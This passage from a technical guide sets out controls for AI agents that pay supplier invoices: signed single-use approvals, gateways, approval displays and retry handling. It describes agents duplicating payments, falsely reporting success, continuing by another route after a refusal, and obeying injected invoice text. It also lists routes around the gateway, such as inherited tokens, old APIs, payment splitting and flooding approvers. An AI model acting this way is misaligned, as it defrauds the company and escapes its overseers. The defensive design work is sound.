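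A small company might run the decision point and the issuer as one program. This adds little risk, since an intruder in the decision point can already obtain any visa. Merging the issuer with the gateway is riskier, because one intruder could then make a payment and forge the evidence for it.

### Faramesh: one function decides

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, proposes an "action authorization boundary" between agents and every system they can affect. The boundary computes

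B(A, P, S) ∈ {permit, defer, deny}

where *A* is the action in a fixed form, *P* is the policy, and *S* is the current state, including past spending and any approvals. The action may run if and only if the result is "permit". A person's approval changes *S* and nothing else. For INV-4471, this works as follows:

1. The boundary returns "defer", because the sum is above €5,000 and *S* contains no approval.
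2. The finance manager approves the payment, and the system records this in *S*.
3. The boundary evaluates the payment again. If the company has put the supplier on hold in the meantime, the result is "deny" despite the manager's yes.
4. If the result is "permit", the boundary signs a short-lived permit containing the action's hash, the policy version and a digest of the state. The component that carries out actions refuses any request without one.

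The same inputs always give the same result, so an auditor can rerun an old decision, or test it against a new policy, without running the agent again. If the boundary crashes or lacks information, the action does not run.

Fatmi's conversion to a fixed form involves more judgement than the JSON scheme's. His converter treats requests to "deploy" and to "release" a service to production as the same action. This saves policy writers from listing every synonym, but if the converter wrongly treats two different actions as one, a permit for either will cover both. The design therefore assumes that the converter is sound, along with the decision engine and the log. It also assumes that every route to a target system passes through the boundary (*complete mediation*) and that the target systems obey it. It does not protect against a privileged administrator.

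The tests ran on a single Apple M1 computer. Half the decisions took no more than 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took no more than 9.61. The boundary never permitted an action in 200 forced failures, and none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded without a permit. However, Fatmi reports "coverage" of 0.9993 for normal operation, and he defines coverage so that it falls below 1 only when an action runs without a valid permit. Taken literally, seven actions in 10,000 ran without one. He attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test program, but this does not establish whether those actions ran. Someone other than the designer should repeat this test before a company relies on it.

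### Execution identity: authority from a recorded decision

He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, require several evaluators to approve the same record before any authority exists. They object to leaving the decision to one component because a policy engine may apply its rules correctly to out-of-date facts, and a person may understand the purpose of a request but miss a malformed field.

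They call this record a "justification proof", although it is not a proof in the mathematical sense. For INV-4471, it would contain the proposed payment, a snapshot of the order and the supplier register, the policy version, a risk rating, and a boundary *B*. The boundary is the most that approval can grant: this payment, within five minutes, provided the supplier is not on hold. Each evaluator signs a verdict of approve, reject or abstain. If *A⁺* is the set of evaluators that approve and *A⁻* the set that reject, the system approves when

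no evaluator with a veto rejects, |A⁻| < r, and |A⁺| ≥ k

The company sets the thresholds *r* and *k* according to risk. A veto or *r* rejections end the matter, and any other result goes to further review. After approval, a broker issues a temporary "execution identity" *EI* whose authority can't exceed the boundary:

Scope(EI) ⪯ B

The agent's own role appears in the record as a fact about the request, but it grants nothing.

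The prototype that He and Yu built for cloud operations, such as shutting down a server, had seven evaluators: two for policy, two for the state of dependent systems, one for risk, one that simulated the effect, and one that passed cases to a person. Low-risk changes needed three approvals from at least two of these kinds of evaluator, and high-risk changes needed four approvals from at least three kinds. The identities for destructive actions typically lasted five minutes.

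The guarantees depend on four assumptions: the target system enforces the limits in the identity, nobody can alter the evidence unnoticed, the approval rule works as configured, and the stored record matches the action the agent attempts. In a test with 10,000 synthetic requests, the prototype blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe ones. A single policy check that left the agent with its standing permissions let 336 of them through. The average decision took 58 milliseconds, excluding any wait for a person.

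The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. With one evaluator in place of the group, 61 of 200 malformed verdicts would have led to approval. Without the execution identity, all 300 attempts to change an action after approval became possible, because the target system could again check only the agent's broad permissions. This is good evidence for issuing a narrow permission after the decision, whether or not seven evaluators are useful. But He and Yu generated the unsafe requests themselves. They also report that all 2,000 emergency requests went through, but don't say how often the system held up other acceptable requests.

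### Is the separation real?

Components that appear separate in a diagram can all fall to a single break-in, so a company should check what they share, beginning with the process they run in. In Fatmi's local mode, the agent and the boundary usually run in the same process or on the same machine. He says this does not weaken the guarantees, but that holds only while the agent can't run its own code. An agent that can execute a script on that machine may be able to alter the boundary's memory or call the payment system directly. Fatmi concedes elsewhere that building the boundary into the agent's software assumes a trustworthy host. For payments, the issuer and the gateway should run on machines where the agent has no account.

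In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue that an approval protects an action only if an intruder who controls the agent can't produce that approval. A "reply yes to continue" prompt in the agent's own chat fails because the agent also writes there. In *xChk*, MacGuire (2026) describes a service he built that moves approval out of the agent's reach. The approver confirms with a passkey, the service records the action's type, target and arguments, and the agent receives a short-lived grant to retry the action.

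Separate machines can still have the same administrator. If one engineer can deploy the agent, change the policy and copy the issuer's key, then anyone who obtains that engineer's password can do all three. An agent can also gain an administrator's powers by accident, as at PocketOS, where an agent found a token with broad permissions in an unrelated file. The company should give the issuer its own administrators, keep the signing key in hardware that can sign with it but not reveal it, and require two people for any change to the configuration.

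MacGuire's records use an HMAC, a kind of signature that is created and checked with the same secret key, so anyone who can check a record can also forge one. If the gateway checked visas this way, an intruder there could sign new ones, and the daily comparison with the bank statement would show no discrepancy. If visas are instead signed with a private key and the gateway holds only the matching public key, it can check visas but not create them.

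The agent must also be unable to change the policy. An agent that can write to the policy file can raise its limit to €200,000 and then make a payment that the policy allows. Removing access to the file isn't enough if the agent can change the data used to apply the policy. An agent that both maintains the supplier register and proposes payments can change a supplier's account number and then obtain a valid visa. Clark and Wilson's rule that nobody may run a program they have certified applies here with little change. A company can enforce it by treating each change to the policy or the register as a sensitive action with a different approver.

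Separation is hardest to achieve when the reviewing agent is built on the same model as the proposer. Clark and Wilson accepted that colluding employees could defeat separation of duties, but expected collusion to be difficult. Two copies of one model can make the same mistake without colluding. If a line in the invoice causes the proposer to accept that the supplier has changed banks, it may well have the same effect on the reviewer. Using different models should help, since the 27 models in the test that Mellafe Zuvic cites varied greatly in how often they attempted the injected action. How much it helps is unclear, because that test did not pair proposers with reviewers.

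Different models can also fail together if they rely on the same data. Suppose each of three reviewers misses one bad payment in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss the same payment only once in a thousand. But if 5% of bad payments come from an error in the supplier register, and all three rely on that register, they will all miss at least 50 in a thousand. He and Yu also warn that evaluators can share a data source or a model failure. Their own evaluators run separately but all receive the same record, so an error in its snapshot could mislead all of them. When a supplier's bank account changes, calling the supplier on the number in the original contract would protect the payment better than adding an eighth evaluator.

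### Rules, models and people as reviewers

Fixed rules are fast and predictable, and injected text can't change their decisions, but any case their author did not foresee has to go to a person. In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) measured the size of this drawback. They wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian rules, and two people independently labelled each one allow, review or deny, agreeing on every case. The researchers then compared these labels with the decisions of three rule engines and of Gemma 4 31B, a language model.

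Each rule engine matched the labels in 80% of cases, and Gemma in 97%. Neither the engines nor Gemma allowed anything that the annotators would have stopped. The engines' errors were all unnecessary reviews, with each engine sending a person 30 of the 80 cases that could have gone ahead automatically. The researchers had given all three engines equivalent policies, so their identical scores don't amount to three independent judgments.

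The result is encouraging for model reviewers but does not justify letting one make the final decision. Only 70 of the scenarios called for review or denial, and a reviewer that wrongly allowed 1% of such cases would have about an even chance of wrongly allowing none of the 70. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues did not run Gemma on their separate benchmark of forged and contradictory evidence. They conclude that a model may classify requests and gather evidence, but that fixed rules should determine the final decision.

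For supplier payments, a sensible compromise is to let a model refer a payment to the finance manager for review but never release one that the rules would have sent there. A deceived model could still fail to raise a concern, but it couldn't remove a check that the rules require. The company would give up most of the labour saving, since the unnecessary reviews would remain. It could recover some of the saving by letting the model release small payments, up to a weekly total it can afford to lose.

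People can notice things that neither rules nor models have been set up to look for, but not reliably. A finance manager might know, for example, that a supplier has stopped trading. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 adults from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action, another saw only those that a model had flagged, and a third first wrote its own "allow", "ask" or "never" rules.

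| Group | Average prompts per person | Out-of-scope actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model chose what to ask | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The model flagged all seven out-of-scope actions, but people then approved nearly half of them. The participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was working. Asking fewer questions evidently did not make the answers more careful. Some approvals were reasonable, though, since nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added participants to the third group without random assignment, and counted their approvals only for the actions their rules sent back to them. A finance manager responsible for the company's money may be stricter than these volunteers, but also has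 many more requests to handle.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many requests start approving them without reading, which is called *approval fatigue*. Some turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and file systems and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

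A long history of approvals is poor evidence that a manager trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another approach, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it respected the limit. A gateway can enforce a refusal without the agent's cooperation, because every other route to the payment system also requires a visa.

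### What the approver must see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better information leads to better approvals. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions cause the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The recipient is permitted and the filename looks harmless, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

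Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
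| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of the last step, organising those facts around the consequence, is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points in its favour, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. Half the requests were unsafe, far more than a finance manager would meet, and people tend to be less watchful when bad requests are rare. Even with the best display, these volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, so a company shouldn't treat a manager's approval as a guarantee that a request is safe.

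The study also shows why approving the exact action is necessary but not sufficient. For INV-4471, the finance manager should see the amount, the full account number, the invoice, and the matching order and delivery record. The screen should also show whether the account has changed since the last payment and whether the company has already paid this invoice. At 33 seconds each, the week's 40 invoices would take about 22 minutes. Four hundred would take about 3 hours and 40 minutes, and the manager would be unlikely to read the last as closely as the first.

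All of this information must come from software that the agent can't influence. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that converts the requested action into a fixed form and generates the approval card from it. The user's passkey signs the action's digest, and the gateway carries out only the stored action. A passkey does not display what it signs, so the user depends on an accurate card. If the agent writes the card, the manager approves the agent's description, which may differ from the payment.

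The researchers gave both kinds of card to 15 language models acting as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the trusted card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. These figures don't measure how often people would catch an attack, since no people took part. Using a separate phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted card on the agent's own machine, although the phone would matter if an intruder controlled that machine.

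### Fewer questions for the finance manager

The usual remedy for fatigue is to ask only about actions that matter. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) ranks actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The system applies its prohibitions first, then lets low-risk actions through, and sends the rest to a person. For supplier payments, the tiers might look like this:

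| Payment | Decision |
|---|---|
| To an account that changed in the last 30 days | Deny until an employee has telephoned the supplier |
| Up to €5,000, with a matching order and delivery record | Allow |
| €5,000.01 to €25,000, or with a record missing | Ask the finance manager |
| Above €25,000 | Ask the finance manager and the chief financial officer |

The first row has priority over the others, however small the payment. The limits must also apply to the total owed to each supplier over a period. Otherwise the agent could split INV-4471 into four payments of €4,600, none of which would reach the finance manager. Dishonest employees have long split payments this way to stay below their own approval limits.

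Asking the manager to approve a whole plan also reduces the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this among the options in current designs, along with letting the user edit a request before approving it. Approving a plan works well for a payment batch, where the manager can see every line, but it is risky if the agent will fill in the accounts later. If the manager edits a request, for example by changing €18,400 to €18,000 because some goods arrived damaged, the result is a new action, and the decision point should evaluate it before the issuer signs anything.

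Agents must not be able to wear an approver down with repeated requests, either by accident or because an attacker controls them. Kodathala and colleagues found that none of the seven agent runtimes they could measure limited the number of approval requests within a run. Their own design caps pending requests, merges duplicates and locks out an agent after repeated refusals. Even so, flooding a simulated human approver with requests succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials. A company can do better by treating a sudden burst of requests as a fault, suspending the agent and having someone other than the overloaded approver investigate.

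## How is a visa checked and limited to one use?

Once the finance manager has approved INV-4471 and the issuer has signed a visa, the agent submits the payment and the visa to the gateway. The gateway then takes eight steps:

1. Authenticate the caller. The agent proves that it holds the key named in the visa.
2. Verify the signature with the issuer's public key, and check that the visa names this gateway and has not expired.
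3. Match the exact request. The gateway computes the action digest of the submitted payment and compares it with the digest in the visa.
4. Claim the single use. In storage that all the company's gateways share, the gateway changes the visa's status from "unused" to "claimed" and records a number for this attempt.
5. Recheck current policy, in case the company has put the supplier on hold since the issuer signed.
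6. Fetch a credential for the payment system, which the agent never sees.
7. Send the payment, labelled with the attempt number.
8. Record the outcome as paid, refused or unknown.

The matching has to come before the claim. Otherwise, anyone who could get a request as far as the claim could use up the visa by attaching it to the wrong payment, and the supplier would have to wait. The visa is used up from step 4 onwards, whatever happens, so if the policy has changed or the credential service is down, the agent has to ask for a new one.

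*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) uses almost the same sequence for agents that manage servers. It fetches the credential before rechecking the policy, which leaves less time for a late policy change to go unnoticed but sometimes produces a credential that the gateway never uses.

The example company's gateway stores the payment system's credential itself. In KedgeFlow, a separate broker exchanges the caller's credential for one that works only at the target system, and the gateway never forwards the agent's token. The gateway should also remove credentials from error messages, since some software includes the full failed request in them.

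### A changed account and a double claim

If injected text has changed the supplier's account number since the issuer signed the visa, the request passes steps 1 and 2 but fails at step 3, because the digests differ. The visa is still unused, so the agent can submit the correct payment with it.

Simultaneous use is harder to catch because both requests are correct. The company may run two gateways for reliability, and the agent's software may start two workers on the same task. If each gateway reads the visa's status and then updates it, this can happen:

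| Time | Gateway A | Gateway B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Reads "unused" | |
| 1 ms | | Reads "unused" |
| 2 ms | Writes "claimed" | |
| 3 ms | | Writes "claimed" |
| 4 ms | Sends €18,400 | Sends €18,400 |

Both gateways followed the rule, and the supplier receives €36,800. Faster software would make the overlap rarer but not impossible, and an attacker can send thousands of pairs of requests until one pair overlaps.

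The gateway therefore has to check the status and change it in one indivisible operation, such as this database command:

`UPDATE visas SET status = 'claimed', attempt = 'A-9032' WHERE visa = 'V-5518' AND status = 'unused'`

The database applies competing commands to the same record one at a time. The first command changes one record, and its gateway goes on to step 5. The second matches no unused visa and changes nothing, so its gateway refuses the payment.

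This works only if both gateways use the same record. Two databases that copy changes to each other every few seconds could each accept a claim on the same visa. Restoring an old backup can also make a spent visa look unused, although with a five-minute expiry, most such visas will have expired by the time the restoration finishes.

### When the reply never arrives

Suppose the gateway sends a payment request and the connection times out. The request may have been lost, it may still be waiting in a queue to be processed, or the payment may have gone through and the reply been lost. The gateway can't tell which happened. If it restores the visa and the agent tries again, the supplier gets paid twice unless the original request was lost.

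The gateway must therefore record the outcome as unknown and leave the visa marked as used. *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026), a proposal to the internet's main standards body, likewise requires a system to use up a single-use permission before or when the action takes effect, and never to treat a timeout as permission.

An obvious remedy is to check the payment system before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works with nine language models and six simulated services, including billing and email. He introduced faults such as lost replies and delayed requests, and a hidden ledger recorded every effect. He ran 25,930 trials, most with an instruction to do everything exactly once.

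When an action had taken effect and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of trials, because they nearly always checked for the action's effect first. When the original request was still on its way, the same models produced a duplicate in 56% of trials. They checked, found no effect, and tried again, and then the original request took effect.

Li proves that no amount of looking can solve this. Let *T* be the longest an agent waits before it repeats a payment that never went through, λ the delay before a new payment appears in a lookup, and δ the time from the timeout until the original request takes effect. If

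δ > T + λ

then every lookup before the retry gives the same answer whether the original request is lost or merely late. An agent that repeats the payment in one case will repeat it in the other, and the late request then makes a second payment. An agent that never repeats the payment avoids duplicates, but leaves the supplier unpaid whenever the request was lost.

Waiting works if the company knows the longest possible delay. When every late request in Li's tests took effect after 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got the right result in 99% of trials. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour succeeded in only 84% of trials, and the average trial took about 50 simulated minutes.

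The better remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that the sender attaches to a request. The receiving service carries out a request with a given label at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li let every service accept such keys, the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents repeated 432 late requests under the original key, and none led to a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second, for example by adding "-retry1". A gateway can prevent both mistakes by attaching the attempt number from step 4 as the key and ignoring any key the agent supplies.

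Li chose how often each fault occurred, so his percentages don't estimate how often real payments go wrong. They do show that a better model doesn't remove the need for a payment system that recognises repeated payments, and that the agent's own report is poor evidence of the outcome. In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### Four ways to recover

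Marla and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Permission to Retry*, compared four rules for recovering from an interruption, using a refund as their example. They tested each rule on 42 cases, combining 14 sequences of events with three kinds of payment service: one that recognises repeated keys for a limited time, one that can only answer queries about past requests, and one that can do neither. In 15 of the cases, the correct response was to refuse the refund, and all four rules did so.

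| Rule after an interruption | Cases handled correctly | Refunds completed correctly | Left as unknown | Cases with duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with a new key | 30 | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| Check that permission still stands, then send with a new key | 36 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Send again with the original key | 31 | 16 | 0 | 9 |
| Look up the earlier attempt and never resend | 42 | 21 | 6 | 0 |

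The original key failed where the service did not recognise keys or no longer had this one on record. That rule also sent some refunds again after the requester had lost permission to make them, which counted as an error in this test.

The rule of never resending did best because it used information the system already had. If the service's confirmation had reached the software before the interruption, the software could finish its records without contacting the service again. If no confirmation had arrived and a lookup did not determine the outcome, the software left the outcome as unknown and kept the money reserved so that nobody could spend it on something else.

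The results were the same on two widely used workflow systems, LangGraph and Temporal, but this is weak confirmation because both ran the same recovery code. Marla and Bhatnagar also wrote the rules, the simulated services and the program that judged them. The table usefully lists ways each rule can fail, but its cases are not a sample of real interruptions.

An empty lookup therefore doesn't justify a new visa for INV-4471. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) makes the same point about a service that correctly reports no payment while an older request is still in transit. It adds that an expired idempotency key doesn't justify a retry either. The company can issue a new visa once the payment system confirms it has cancelled the original request. If the system can't confirm this, someone has to call the bank.

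### A new visa for an old approval

An agent that receives a timeout may also ask the issuer for another visa. If the issuer keeps a record of only the visas it has signed, it finds that the payment is approved and signs another visa with a new one-use number. The gateway has no record of that number, so it accepts the visa and pays the supplier again, even though the finance manager approved only one payment. The one-use check does not prevent this because the agent has used each visa only once.

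Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, use the term *semantic replay* for an agent proposing an action equivalent to one it has already proposed. They ran three families of language models through 10,152 trials in which the outcome of a high-risk action was uncertain, and semantic replay occurred in 39.8% of them. The rate was 58% after a lost reply and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. The agents were not under attack, so an issuer should expect repeated requests in ordinary use.

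The remedy is to count uses of the approval as well as uses of the visa. Xu and colleagues define an authorisation as

α = (σ, e, b)

where σ is the action, *e* the particular confirmation that a person gave, and *b* the number of times the action may happen. The issuer keeps one lasting record for each pair of σ and *e*. For INV-4471, the pair is the payment and the finance manager's approval, and *b* is 1. When the agent asks again, the issuer finds the record and returns the existing visa. The number of payments should then obey

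payments made ≤ visas claimed ≤ visas issued ≤ b

The issuer and the gateway can enforce the last two limits by themselves. The limit on payments made requires the payment system to recognise the idempotency key. When Xu and colleagues removed that ability from their simulated target system, duplicates appeared. With it in place, they stopped and restarted the software in 12,000 trials and caused no duplicates.

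The issuer also has to recognise the same action when the agent describes it differently. In a separate test, simple text comparison accepted 13.9% of equivalent requests as new ones. Rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9%. Repeated payments are easy to recognise if the record includes the invoice number. A second approval from the finance manager would still create a new allowance, so her screen should show any earlier attempt whose outcome is unknown.

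Designers disagree about whether a gateway may resend the original request. Xu and colleagues allow this with the same key, even if someone has since tried to withdraw the permission. Marla and Bhatnagar require the permission to still be in force, and KedgeFlow's gateway never resends. For supplier payments, resending seems reasonable only if the payment system documents how long it stores keys and that period has not ended, because a late payment is usually much easier to correct than a duplicate.

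### KedgeFlow's design and guarantees

KedgeFlow brings the exact match, the single claim and the retained outcome together in one design. He and Yu modelled it on OpenFlow, a networking standard in which a central controller sets the rules and separate switches enforce them. They divide an agent system into three "planes":

- The agent plane contains the agent and its planning software. It proposes actions, and the design assumes that an attacker may control all of it.
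- The control plane holds the policies, evaluates evidence, issues visas and keeps the record of outcomes.
- The enforcement plane contains the gateway and an adapter that translates each approved action into one fixed command for the target system. Only this plane may use the target's credentials.

Each visa draws on an allowance that permits one use. If the issuer replaces a visa before anyone has claimed it, the new visa draws on the same allowance and the old one stops working, so the replacement doesn't add a second use. However, KedgeFlow does not detect when the issuer creates two allowances for the same invoice. The issuer has to prevent that itself, for instance with the records that Xu and colleagues propose.

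He and Yu prove two properties, each under stated assumptions. The first is that at most one attempt can claim an allowance. This holds if issuing, replacing and claiming each check and update the same lasting record in one indivisible step, if nobody can restore an earlier version of that record, and if no action can go ahead without a claim. The proof is that a claim requires the record to be unclaimed and changes it to claimed, so no later claim can succeed.

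The other property concerns every request *d* that the gateway sends to the target. For each one, there is a visa *G* for a proposal *q*, an authenticated caller *x*, a claim *c* and a final policy check *a*, such that

Issued(q, G) ∧ Exact(G, q, x, d) ∧ Claim(c, b) ∧ Authorise(a, b) ∧ Dispatch(d, b), with c ≺ a ≺ d

The symbol ≺ means "happens before", and *b* ties the claim, the check and the request to the same visa and the same attempt. The gateway sends a request only if the issuer signed a visa for exactly that action, the gateway claimed the visa, and the policy still allowed the action after the claim. This holds even if an attacker controls the agent. It assumes that the issuer is trustworthy and independent of the agent, the gateway identifies callers correctly, nobody can forge a visa or find two actions with the same digest, the shared record never returns to an earlier state,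 and every route to the target passes through these checks.

Neither property guarantees that the target acts exactly once. For example, the network could deliver the same request twice, and the target would have to detect the duplicate.

### KedgeFlow's tests

To test the single claim, He and Yu created 82 allowances and made either 32 or 128 simultaneous requests for each. Of the 6,560 requests, 82 succeeded, exactly one per allowance, and the store rejected the other 6,478. These requests involved only the shared record, so He and Yu tested the rest of the path separately.

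| Situation | Visas issued | Claims | Changes to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions or a forged approval | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent changes the target or the parameters after approval | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent presents a visa meant for another gateway | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 simultaneous calls with one visa | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lost reply, followed by another call | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful action under a deliberately permissive policy | 1 | 1 | 1 |

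In the lost-reply case, the target made the change and then returned an error. The gateway recorded the outcome as unknown and refused the agent's next call, even though that call had a new request number.

The harmful action in the last row succeeded because the policy allowed it, and every later check confirmed only that the action matched what the issuer had authorised.

The results support only the claim that the code enforces single use and exact matching under controlled conditions. The three members of the shared store all ran on one workstation, so the tests did not cover network failures between them. The target was a mock-up that checked the conditions and made its change in one operation, which a real payment system may not do. The approvals and callers' identities were synthetic, and a script played the compromised agent.

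He and Yu also did not test what happens if the gateway crashes partway through the sequence. They list five points where it could stop, from just after the claim to just after the target's reply. After a crash at some of these points, the record would show that the visa was spent but not whether the gateway had contacted the target. The company would have the lost-reply problem without even a recorded timeout to investigate.

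### Two safe shutdowns can add up to an outage

A single-use visa prevents an approved action from being repeated, but it does not coordinate different actions. In an example from He and Yu, a service runs on three servers and needs at least two. One agent gets permission to take the first server out of service for maintenance, and another agent gets permission for the second. Each request is safe when the decision point considers it, because all three servers are running. Each agent then uses its visa once, on the right server, which leaves the service with only one server.

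The same thing can happen with money. Suppose the company has €30,000 in its paying account. The decision point approves €18,400 for INV-4471 and, a moment later, €15,000 for another invoice. Each payment passes a check against the balance, but together they exceed it by €3,400.

The decision point could solve this by reserving the money when it approves a payment, so that the second check uses a balance of €11,600. If the outcome of the first payment is unknown, the reservation has to stay in place until someone determines whether it went through. KedgeFlow does not reserve money this way, and He and Yu present the example as a reason to add reservations.

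The target system can also enforce the condition itself, ideally by checking the balance and making the payment in one operation. If the gateway's adapter checks the balance just before sending the payment, another payment can still go through after the check. If the adapter checks only afterwards, it can report an overdraft but not prevent it. A company should find out which of these methods its payment system supports before relying on a condition written into a visa.

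### Routes around the gateway

These checks are useless if the agent can reach the payment system another way. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of *complete mediation*, which requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. This includes access during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when engineers are most tempted to switch the checks off. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the authority may have changed.

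The US Air Force faced the same problem when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. By 1972, its advisers were calling for a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a program, file or device against a list of what the user may do. Nobody should be able to tamper with the mechanism or bypass it, and it should be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely. Nobody can test a language model that fully, which is a good reason to keep language models out of the gateway.

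For the accounts-payable agent, the usual side routes are these:

| Route | How the agent could avoid the visa | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct API | It calls the payment system itself, perhaps through an old address that the company forgot | The payment system accepts payments only with the gateway's credential, at every address |
| Shell | It runs a payment program or database tool installed on its machine | The machine has no such tools, no stored credentials and no network path to the payment system |
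| Inherited token | It, or another agent it starts, finds a token in a file or in the settings passed to a new program | New programs start without the old program's tokens, and the company replaces any it finds lying about |
| Administrator client | It uses a support console to mark an invoice as approved or edit a payment in the queue | Administrators sign in separately, and sensitive changes need a visa too |
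| Remote session | It uses a browser in which an employee is logged in to the bank | The agent works in its own browser, without employees' sessions |

PocketOS lost its database through two of these together, an inherited token and an older API address. Limiting what the agent could do through its own software would not have closed either route, because the agent could still send requests by other means. Under Das's strict test, a gateway counts as the point of control only if the action is technically impossible without its approval. A gateway that detects a bad payment and sends an alert while the payment goes ahead fails this test.

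He and Yu tried three direct requests to their mock target, and all three failed. The target refused a caller with a valid certificate but no credential from the broker, and a caller without a certificate could not connect. The target therefore enforced its rules on those routes, but the tests do not rule out an agent stealing the credential, which the test program itself could access.

Closing the side routes also makes the company depend on the gateway. If the shared store or the credential broker fails, no payments go out, and somebody will want an emergency route. That route needs its own control, such as requiring two people to sign in to the bank's website, and the agent must not be able to use the route. Comparing visas with the bank statement each day can then reveal payments made through a route nobody had listed.

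### What a receipt proves

After the payment, the gateway signs a receipt containing the visa, the payment's digest, the attempt number, the time and the outcome the payment system reported. An auditor with the issuer's public key can confirm that the issuer authorised this exact payment to this supplier, but not that the decision was correct. The gateway's signature shows that somebody with the gateway's key recorded the outcome.

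The evidence that the supplier received the money is weaker. A receipt marked "paid" means the gateway recorded the payment system's report of a payment. A confirmation signed by the payment system would be better evidence, because an intruder in the gateway couldn't forge it, and the bank statement is better still. KedgeFlow changes an outcome from unknown to completed only when the target's evidence matches the attempt, the allowance and the visa, and refers to a specific operation. An invoice marked as settled would not be enough, because an employee might have paid it by hand. He and Yu have not yet built signed gateway receipts.

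A signature makes an altered receipt easy to detect but does not reveal a missing one. To make deletions detectable, the gateway can include in each receipt a hash of the one before it. If somebody deletes the receipt for INV-4471, the hash in the next receipt no longer matches any remaining receipt. An intruder with the gateway's key could still rewrite the whole chain, and anyone able to delete files could remove the most recent receipts without leaving a gap. The company can limit both risks by regularly sending the latest hash to a machine that the gateway can't alter. Auditors can then detect later changes to any receipt that the hash covers.

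Even an intact chain does not show what software wrote it. Sokolov (2026) notes in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* that someone could replace an agent's model or disable its safety filter, and the agent would still produce correctly signed records. Moving the signing key from the agent to the gateway helps, but then the auditor has to trust the gateway's software.

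*Remote attestation*, in which a security chip reports on the state of the machine, is one way to check that software. The chip keeps running hashes of the software that started on the machine. When a verifier sends it a random number, the chip signs the hashes together with that number. Sokolov added the outcome of an agent's action to the same hashes, so that changing the outcome would invalidate the chip's report.

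Sokolov tested this with Project Veraison, an open-source verifier. It accepted a genuine report and rejected one with a changed outcome and another with a single altered byte in the signature. But it accepted an old report sent again, because its rules for this kind of chip did not compare the random number in the report with the one it had just issued. An intruder could therefore have presented a report from before the break-in as current. Sokolov wrote a short correction, and the verifier then rejected the old report.

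The test simulated the chip in software, and the verifier already had a reference value calculated from the correct outcome. An auditor of real payments would need a trustworthy source for that value each time. For INV-4471, the outcome is easier to check against the bank statement. Attestation is more useful for detecting changes to the gateway's software.

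## What happens when circumstances change after the visa is issued?

The issuer signs the visa for INV-4471 at 10:00, and the agent submits the payment at 10:04. Several things could happen in between:

- The supplier writes that it has closed its old bank account, and an employee enters a new account number in the supplier register.
- The finance manager who approved the payment leaves the company.
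- The warehouse finds that half the goods are broken, and the buyer disputes the invoice.

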